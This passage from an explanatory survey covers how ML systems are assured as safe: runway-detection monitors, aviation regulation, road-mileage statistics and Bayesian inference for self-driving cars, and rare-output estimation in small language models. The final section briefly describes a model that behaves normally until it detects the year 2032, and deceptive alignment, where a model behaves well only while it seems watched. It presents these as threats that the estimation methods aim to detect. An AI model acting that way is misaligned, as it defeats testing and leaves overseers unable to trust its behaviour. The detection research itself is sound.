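
Dario and colleagues divide this work among three monitors and explain them with a diagram of all the pictures the camera could produce. A large region contains the pictures that satisfy the ODD. A smaller region inside it contains those that resemble the training data. A third region, the model scope, contains the pictures that the network gets right. It covers most of the training region and extends into the rest of the ODD. The pictures in this table are invented examples.

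| Zone | Example picture | Monitor that should reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A runway 8 km away | ODD monitor |
| Inside the ODD, unlike the training data, network wrong | A runway on white salt flats, with the box around a dry channel | OOD monitor |
| Inside the ODD, unlike the training data, network right | The same runway from closer, with the box in the right place | None, but the OOD monitor will probably reject it |
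| Like the training data, network wrong | A runway in farmland, with the box around a taxiway | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
| Like the training data, network right | The same runway, with the box in the right place | None |

The diagram puts the training region wholly inside the ODD because developers are supposed to collect data that matches the ODD, but a third of LARD's training pictures fell outside it.

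The framework also defines "OOD monitor" more narrowly than usual, as one that uses only the picture and other sensor data. Softmax scores and feature distances, which most researchers call OOD detectors, count here as out-of-model-scope monitors, because an unusual value inside the network can come from an unusual picture or from the network mishandling an ordinary one.

In the experiment, the ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the picture (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects it if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. Both run before the network, and the out-of-model-scope monitor runs after it. This third monitor groups the last-layer values recorded from correct detections in training and encloses each group in a box of permitted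 ranges. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

### What the monitors caught

The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two cover. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of pictures, although it found only 78.1% of the runways, which implies an error rate of at least 21.9%. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

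| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

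Together, the monitors rejected nearly half of the wrong outputs, but they rejected 41% of all pictures to do so. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all pictures, while rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught 8.2%. A crew using only the accepted pictures would still get a wrong box in more than one picture in six.

Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than chance. About 38% of the pictures it rejected had wrong outputs, compared with 22% for each of the other two. The gain from using all three monitors together is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected pictures at random would also show nearly additive gains. Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in a safety-critical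 system.

A second experiment used the same pictures, degraded by brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor caught every error under the lightest noise, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the pictures. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of pictures, almost the same share as without blur, evidently because the blur hardly changed the four properties. Even with the out-of-model-scope monitor added, 27.5% of all pictures had wrong outputs that both monitors accepted.

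The zones depend on the sensors. For example, the ODD excludes fog, but this ODD monitor has no weather data and can't reject a foggy picture, so the OOD monitor has to. In light fog, the OOD monitor and the out-of-model-scope monitor together accepted wrong outputs on 12.6% of pictures and rejected good outputs on 35.1%.

### Conditions for people and arrays for networks

The ODD monitor applied its rule correctly, but the network's error rate was nearly as high inside the cone (19.6%) as outside it (22.4%). Staying inside the cone therefore gives an aircraft almost no protection from the network's mistakes. Rejecting pictures taken outside the cone is still defensible, because the developers trained the network only for approaches inside it.

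Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this mismatch is fundamental. People describe an operating domain in terms such as visibility, runway slope and time of day, but a network receives an array of numbers. The set of arrays it handles well need not have a boundary that matches any of those terms. In one of their examples, a detector from the same YOLOv5 family as the runway network labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus, and no list of weather conditions and road layouts would have excluded that picture.

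They conclude that relying too much on the human description will give engineers false confidence, and that tightening it or adding training data will at best close a few more gaps. Engineers would still design the network around the human domain, but would then probe the trained network to find the domain it really has and use the gaps between the two in a safety analysis. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and no other part of the system could deal with it.

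The landing results support their warning that the conditions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for a network. The heaviest fog raised the error rate to 29.3%, while the lightest noise, which a pilot could probably see through easily, raised it to 31.9%. Medium noise raised it to 60%.

Ryan and McDermid say they don't know whether their remedy is feasible. Somebody would have to translate a region of pixel arrays back into terms that a safety analyst can use. Crews also need the human description, because they have to decide whether to use the system before the approach, when they have only a weather report and a runway chart, which they can't compare with a map of pixel arrays.

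### Deriving the conditions from records

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* still describes the permitted conditions in human terms but derives their boundary from recorded data. Experts can usually state a range for each condition, but they find it much harder to say which combinations belong together, such as which landing speeds suit which weather.

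1. Collect records of the operating conditions, each a list of numbers, and mark any known to be outside the intended domain. Set some of the permitted records aside.
2. Merge records that are closer together than the instruments can distinguish, so that a state recorded a thousand times counts once.
3. As in kernel density estimation, centre a kernel on each remaining permitted record xᵢ. Its value αᵢ(x) is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance.
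4. Set the widths from the data. If d̃ is the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, N the number of records and dᵢₖ the gap between record i and its nearest neighbour in condition k, the squared width in that condition is, apart from a tiny lower limit,

$$\sigma_{ik}^2 = \tilde d^{\,2}\,\ln N \; e^{-d_{ik}/\tilde d}$$

5. Combine the kernels into a single affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

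6. If a record marked as outside has an affinity above a chosen limit, such as 0.01, shrink the kernel that contributes most to it. Repeat until every such record is below the limit.
7. Choose the acceptance threshold so that at most a stated share of permitted records, such as 10%, will fall below it, using the records set aside in step 1.

For example, if three kernels have values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at a new condition, that condition's affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. With 1,000 records, the widest kernels have a width of about 2.6 typical gaps, enough to join neighbouring records into one region. An isolated record gets a narrow kernel, so it supports little beyond itself.

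The real-world test used data from aircraft collision avoidance, the task of ACAS Xu, because the true operating domain was already known. The data included 622,110 records for a vertical system and 385,925 for a horizontal one. Over 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were truly permitted. However, it accepted only 59% of the permitted conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because large parts of the domain had no records.

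In another test, the permitted records left out a region of the vertical system's domain. The smallest convex shape around those records accepted 54.7% of new points from that region, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%. Adding records that marked the region as excluded reduced the kernel method's rate to 0.55%.

More conditions make the task harder, and the landing cone already has six. In a synthetic test with five conditions, sparse data and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the region and the true one was at most 2.9% of their combined volume at the default kernel width. A narrower kernel raised this to as much as 59%. Choosing the threshold as in step 7 keeps the share of wrongly excluded records on target, but it can't correct a badly shaped region.

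The paper states that the result shows where records are dense, not where operation is safe. If the permitted records include a dangerous condition, the domain will include it too. The method also never runs the network, so it doesn't answer Ryan and McDermid's objection. Engineers could label each record by whether the network's output was correct, but this would probably help little for the landing network, because position and attitude relative to the cone barely predicted its errors.

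### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The aviation news service AIN reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its technical guidance, the Concept Paper, for comment until 12 August. This version extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

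In a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests asking how the operator will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

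Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring monitoring of environmental conditions during operation and a check that they match the training distribution. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, explains that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Such a guarantee is an average over that distribution, so the network can still make errors on ordinary pictures like the taxiway in the farmland.

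The guidance gives less detail on how to derive requirements for the network from those for the aircraft. Pai notes that it doesn't explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a permitted failure rate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the same gap for operating conditions, because the guidance offers little advice on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the network.

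Coverage may be the hardest requirement to meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. If we divide each of the landing cone's six numbers into ten intervals, there are a million cells, and the 6,410 training pictures can occupy at most 0.64% of them. This calculation doesn't include differences in runway or lighting. With two intervals each, there are only 64 cells and plenty of pictures to fill them, but a single cell then includes approaches from both 150 metres and 2.8 km.

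## Self-driving cars: road miles, simulated rare events and unknown hazards

A driverless taxi meets far more combinations of road, weather and traffic than an aircraft on its landing approach, and nobody can check them all in advance. A simpler kind of evidence is how far the car has driven and how often it has crashed. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving this evidence requires.

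In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, treating each mile as a test, self-driving cars must cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing would take longer if a death occurred, and other safety questions would also take longer to answer.

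| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

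*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error matters for cars much safer than human drivers. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, the approximation gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required for a car with no deaths at all. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. The 275 million figure doesn't rely on the approximation, and the 11 billion figure is hardly affected because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance.

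### What the driverless fleets have driven

Waymo has the largest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at about 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

Passing that mark doesn't prove that the cars cause no more deaths than people do, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

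The published comparisons cover less severe outcomes, which are more common.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The percentages for the separate cities imply that the last row contains three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small count, the true reduction is very likely between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right.

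A driverless fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, rather than the rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. By the same reasoning, Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is too strict for a fleet that counts every death in any crash it is involved in. Waymo compares its cars with crashed vehicles and also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

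The injury benchmark includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without this allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figures also include old cars, but in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside who could be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty miles probably account for part of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the equally large reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags work in an empty car too.

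The comparisons also ignore fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of all crashes involving a vehicle includes such a death even if no driver could have prevented it. This avoids arguments about blame, and the same rule applies to human drivers.

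An outside study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but weaker evidence about other roads and the current software. The benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

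Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash. On those miles alone, the 95% upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21. Any stronger claim requires assuming that the newest version is at least as safe as the old ones.

Other fleets publish less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), reports that Baidu's robotaxis had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October 2026. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said their safety record was about ten times that of human drivers. Nobody can check that claim without a definition of a crash, a benchmark and a separate figure for miles driven without a safety driver.

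Some engineers have dismissed the RAND calculation because these fleets are so large. In a mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones called its 400-year estimate for the 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked how to justify putting cars on the road in large numbers, and a large fleet's record is available only after that decision. By then, the public has already been exposed to the risk. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that early use might improve the cars sooner and save more lives overall.

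### Simulated traffic that creates dangerous encounters

Simulation can supply evidence before deployment. Engineers record how people drive and estimate the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation, such as how often a driver two car lengths ahead in the next lane cuts in. Simulated cars then choose their manoeuvres with these probabilities while the driving software under test reacts to them. If the probabilities are right, the software crashes as often in the simulation as it would on the road. Because crashes are rare on the road, most of the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving.

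Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, made the surrounding traffic more dangerous and corrected the results by importance sampling. Most of the time, their simulated cars behave like the recorded drivers. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that a nearby car will make a dangerous manoeuvre. The program records the natural and the altered probability of each such manoeuvre, and a crash counts with the weight

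$$w = \prod_t \frac{\text{natural probability of manoeuvre } t}{\text{altered probability of manoeuvre } t}$$

Suppose human drivers cut in very closely on one drive in 10,000, and brake hard after one in 100 of those cut-ins. The simulation is altered so that drivers do each half the time. A crash after both manoeuvres then has a weight of (0.0001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.000004. If 200 of 1,000 simulated drives end in such a crash, the estimated rate is 200 × 0.000004/1,000, or one crash in 1.25 million drives. Ordinary simulation would need 1.25 million drives, on average, to produce one such crash.

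The estimate is unbiased if every sequence of manoeuvres that could cause a crash in natural traffic can still occur in the altered traffic, but it may be very imprecise. Each drive's weight is a product, so if the program altered hundreds of manoeuvres per drive, a few drives could have enormous weights and dominate the result. The network therefore has to learn when to alter manoeuvres and how strongly.

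It learns by reinforcement learning, training by trial and error with a numerical reward. Almost every moment of a drive is irrelevant to whether a crash follows, so the useful signal gets lost. Feng and colleagues remove the uncritical moments from the training data and join the critical ones together, hence "dense" in the title. They report that testing a car in their traffic is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing it in natural traffic.

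They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track. The other vehicles were simulated, and the simulation sent their positions to the car's software, so they could cut in without endangering anyone. This tested the car's decisions and physical response, including real braking, but not whether its cameras would have detected the other vehicles.

The speed-up and additional simulations narrow the error bar around an estimate, but they don't correct errors in the traffic model. If people cut in twice as often and brake twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is four times the estimate, because the two errors multiply.

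The probabilities that matter most, those of rare dangerous manoeuvres, are the hardest to measure. If the recordings contain three examples of a manoeuvre, the expected number for that much driving could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8. A manoeuvre with no examples may get a probability of zero, and then the simulation never includes it, however dangerous it is. People may also behave differently around a driverless taxi than around the cars in the recordings, for instance by cutting in more often because they expect it to yield.

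In another shortcut, described by Bai and colleagues, engineers train a network on past or simulated encounters to predict which ones end in a crash, then calculate the probability of the encounters it marks as dangerous. This adds another source of error, because the result depends on how accurately the network separates safe encounters from dangerous ones.

One way to check the traffic model is to replace the driving software with a simulated human driver and compare its crash rate with that of real drivers. Matching rates would rule out some large errors in the model, but the model might still have errors that cancel out for a human driver and not for driving software, which has different weaknesses.

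### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. To give an invented example, a camera that works as designed may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

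| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked car on a clear road | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar sign that the car passes safely | A reflection that the car mistakes for open road |

Developers are supposed to shrink both hazardous groups. For a known hazard, they can improve the sensors, change the software or exclude the condition from the operational design domain, then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazards through road driving, simulation and accident analysis. A scenario they find moves into the "known" row, and they can then deal with it.

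Learned adversarial traffic can find dangerous combinations of manoeuvres that no engineer thought of, but it misses hazards that involve something the simulator lacks, such as a mattress falling off a roof rack.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises a common scenario-based safety argument, in which developers generate many synthetic test scenarios from a fairly small number of real ones. A perfect pass rate on these tests gives no statistical confidence and can't be converted into an expected number of deaths. The argument also assumes that the original scenarios cover the risks on the road, which Popov calls "simply unjustifiable".

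### The chance of meeting something new

The unknown row can be measured to some extent, because the events already seen contain information about those not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N observations include N₁ kinds of event that occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is

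$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, let kind j have probability pⱼ. The chance that N observations all miss it and the next one is of that kind is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ᴺ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected probability of something new. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N p_j(1-p_j)^{N-1} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ only in their exponents, N and N − 1, and this difference hardly matters when N is large. Nobody needs to know the probabilities or even how many kinds exist.

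Suppose a fleet drives two million miles and logs 10,000 unusual events, one every 200 miles. Analysts sort the events into kinds, and 120 kinds appear only once. The next unusual event then has about a 1.2% chance (120/10,000) of being a new kind, so the fleet should meet a new kind about every 17,000 miles.

Most new events are harmless. If the cars mishandled 5% of past kinds of event the first time they met them, and future kinds are similar, 0.06% of unusual events will be both new and mishandled, or about one every 330,000 miles. Assuming that future kinds are similar is a big assumption, because the kinds that take longest to appear may be harder to handle than those that appeared early.

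The count also depends on how finely analysts divide scenes into types. Every developer knows about construction zones, but a particular arrangement of cones, workers and temporary lane markings may be new. Merging similar events lowers N₁ and makes unknown events seem less likely, while treating every scene as unique makes N₁ equal to N and the estimate 100%. It is useful to group scenes that the car is likely to handle in the same way, but with a neural network it is hard to judge which scenes those are.

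The estimate also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. But one street festival can produce fifty related events, and a fleet that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city draws from a different distribution. The log also omits events that the car fails to notice. And if no kind of event has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though a kind that makes up one in 10,000 events has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 observations.

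### Adding evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A developer also has simulations, track tests and design reviews, and Bayesian inference can combine this evidence, as a prior, with the driving record. But nobody can defend a complete prior for rates this low, and a slightly optimistic prior can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed largely at City, University of London, requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the accident rate is at most some target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

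Suppose the requirement is a rate of at most p, the target ε is stricter than p, and the car has driven N miles without an accident. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, where a clean record is least impressive for a car that meets the target. It puts the remaining belief just above p, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. The confidence that the car meets the requirement is then

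$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^N}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^N + (1-\theta)(1-p)^N}$$

The requirement is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target is a tenth of that. The table shows how many miles without a death are needed to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that the target is met | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
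| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the driving, but only if it justifies 90% confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers. Strigini, who helped to develop this approach, writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have before it. He recalls that he and Bev Littlewood made the same point about airliners in 1993. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to the makers' existing confidence that the probability of an accident was as low as one in a billion per hour.

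If the assessor states a prior belief only about the requirement itself, so that ε equals p, accident-free miles add no confidence that the car meets it. The least favourable prior then puts all the belief at or just above p, and an accident-free record is almost equally likely at either rate.

When accidents occur, the least favourable prior instead makes the safe cars as safe as possible, because an accident is strong evidence against a car that almost never has one. Unless the assessor sets a lower limit on the accident rate, based for example on hardware failures, a single accident could reduce the confidence to zero. In one of Popov's examples, the prior confidence in a rate of at most one accident per 1,000 miles is 2.8%. After two accidents in 500 miles, CBI lowers it to about 0.00013%, whereas a calculation with a full prior and separate road conditions gives 2.2%. Popov considers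 such extreme caution a reason to doubt that CBI is useful in practice.

### When accident-free miles worsen the forecast

Popov, who also works at City, has a more basic objection to CBI and to every other method that uses one overall accident rate. These methods count a mile on an empty motorway the same as a mile through a crowded city centre, so a developer could build up an impressive record on easy roads.

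His alternative, like the cell method, gives each operating condition its own accident rate and weights that rate by the condition's share of the driving, but it treats the rates and shares as uncertain and updates them from the driving record. In his contrived example, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The accident rates are far higher than those of real cars, to keep the numbers simple.

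| Condition | Miles driven | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles: before | After | Expected share of driving: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 123 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 109 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 76 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 65 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 12.5% |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. It rises because the cars spent much more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, and the model now predicts that this will continue. With the original shares of driving in each condition, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95. If the assessor had known the new shares from the start, the initial estimate would have been 3.07, and the accident-free miles would have lowered it to 2.45.

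A method with a single rate reflects only the favourable evidence, so confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles rises from 41% to 56%. In Popov's model, that confidence falls to 36%.

How much this matters depends on whether the test miles reflect where the cars will later drive. Popov's model treats each mile as an independent draw from future use, so 500 miles outweigh the original estimate, which counts as 100 miles. But a car on a motorway usually stays there for many miles, and a test manager may send cars to difficult streets on purpose. In that case the clean record should lower the forecast, and the shares should come from trip data instead. Popov suggests that future work model the sequence of conditions on each drive.

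Some of his figures against CBI are also wrong. He reports that CBI can be more optimistic than an ordinary single-rate calculation with a full prior, giving 92.6% confidence rather than 91.2% that the rate is at most 3 per 1,000 miles. This can't happen when CBI is applied correctly, because it uses the least favourable of a set of priors that includes the full one. The 92.6% comes from taking the 82% prior belief in a rate of at most 3 and placing all of it at 1. Placing it at 3, as the method requires, gives 82%. Popov's own model gives 76%, still below CBI's figure, so he is still right on his main point that CBI is conservative about the prior but not about a change in road conditions.

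In the December 2025 discussion, which was about the RAND report and not Popov's paper, Strigini agreed that the assumption of an unchanging car and environment is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a safety claim that fails when all the evidence is relevant will certainly fail when some of it isn't. This argument supports using CBI to reject weak claims, but not to accept claims that pass. Strigini adds that later work on CBI allows for changes in the car or its use.

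Estimating a separate rate for each condition requires separate evidence for each. Popov's model assumes that miles driven in one condition provide no evidence about the others, although he acknowledges that the same software defect can cause accidents in several. Using a single rate assumes instead that a mile in one condition is equally good evidence about all of them. For Waymo's freeway driving, the first assumption would exclude 271 million miles of city driving, while the second would give those miles the same weight as freeway miles.

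## Small language models: estimating outputs as rare as one in a billion

Road tests and traffic simulations can measure only the failures that occur in them. A language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, may have failures that no test produces. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers in 2026 might never trigger the change, but in 2032 nearly every input could.

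In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call their task low probability estimation. Given a model and an exactly specified input distribution, they estimate the probability that the output has some property, even when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. Specifying the distribution exactly removes one of the main difficulties with the cars and the robot, whose operational distributions nobody knew, and leaves the difficulty of the model itself.

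Both researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the method as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training or under test.

### The test

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. Each reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and gives a logit, or raw score, to each of 48,262 possible next tokens. The model then outputs the token with the highest logit. For a target token t, the probability to estimate is

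$$P_t = \Pr_{x\sim p}\Big[z_t(x) > \max_{i\ne t} z_i(x)\Big]$$

where x is an input drawn from the distribution p and zᵢ(x) is the logit of token i.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python code ending in a colon. In each, the tokens at different positions are independent, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To find the true output probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

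Each estimation method could make only 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model. With that many random inputs, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ has a chance of about 1 in 15,000.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output common and then reweights the results. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position separately. The model's gradient gives an estimate, sᵢ(v), of how much token v at position i would raise the target's logit. The new probabilities are

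$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where a lower value of T makes the change stronger.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when three particular tokens occur in three particular positions, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The target's probability is then 10⁻⁹. If the method raises each token's probability to one half, one input in eight produces the target.

ITGIS is less efficient when tokens matter in combination. If the target needs either A followed by B or C followed by D, raising all four probabilities also produces many useless pairs, such as A followed by D. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by taking a random walk through complete inputs. It proposes changing one token at a time, guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects each change so that the walk visits inputs with the probabilities

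$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}}{Z}$$

Once the walk has found A, it can therefore favour B in the next position. Each success has the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z e^(−z_t(x)/T). The program must also estimate the constant Z, which is the average of e^(z_t(x)/T) over the original distribution.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and extrapolate to values that would produce the target, so they don't need to find an input that produces it.

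The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit and treats this gap as normally distributed. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the target is the output only when the gap falls six standard deviations to zero, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. This estimate is very sensitive to errors. A standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2 would make it 25 times higher. Wu and Hilton used a variant of this formula with constants fitted to known answers.

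Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the 512 activations just before the model calculates its logits.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means changing the coordinates so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most probable way to produce it.
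4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and count the combinations that produce the target:

$$\hat P_t = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces } t\}$$

With n = 65,536, there are 2³² combinations, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used for the true values. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's once and count how many fall inside that interval, without testing every combination.

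The extra combinations help only if a and b both affect the result. Suppose the target needs an unusually high a and an unusual b, each occurring in one input in 10,000. The 65,536 inputs contain about 6.6 examples of each, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the target, and the estimate is 10⁻⁸. If b alone decided the result, combining it with different a's would add no information, and QLD would be no better than ordinary sampling.

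The estimate is right only if a and b are independent. If the unusual b occurs in 1% of the inputs with a high a, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the estimate. If the two never occur together, perhaps because one occurs only with capital letters and the other only without them, the true probability is zero. The recorded inputs would probably not be enough to distinguish these cases, because even at 10⁻⁶ there is only a 6% chance that any of them has both. With more inputs, the estimate converges to 10⁻⁸ even if the true probability is different.

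Whitening removes correlation between activations but does not guarantee that they are independent. For example, if a is a standard normal number and b is a² − 1, their correlation is zero, even though a completely determines b. Zero correlation would imply independence if the activations were jointly Gaussian, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that real activations have heavy tails and a few dimensions with extreme values.

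### Scoring the estimates

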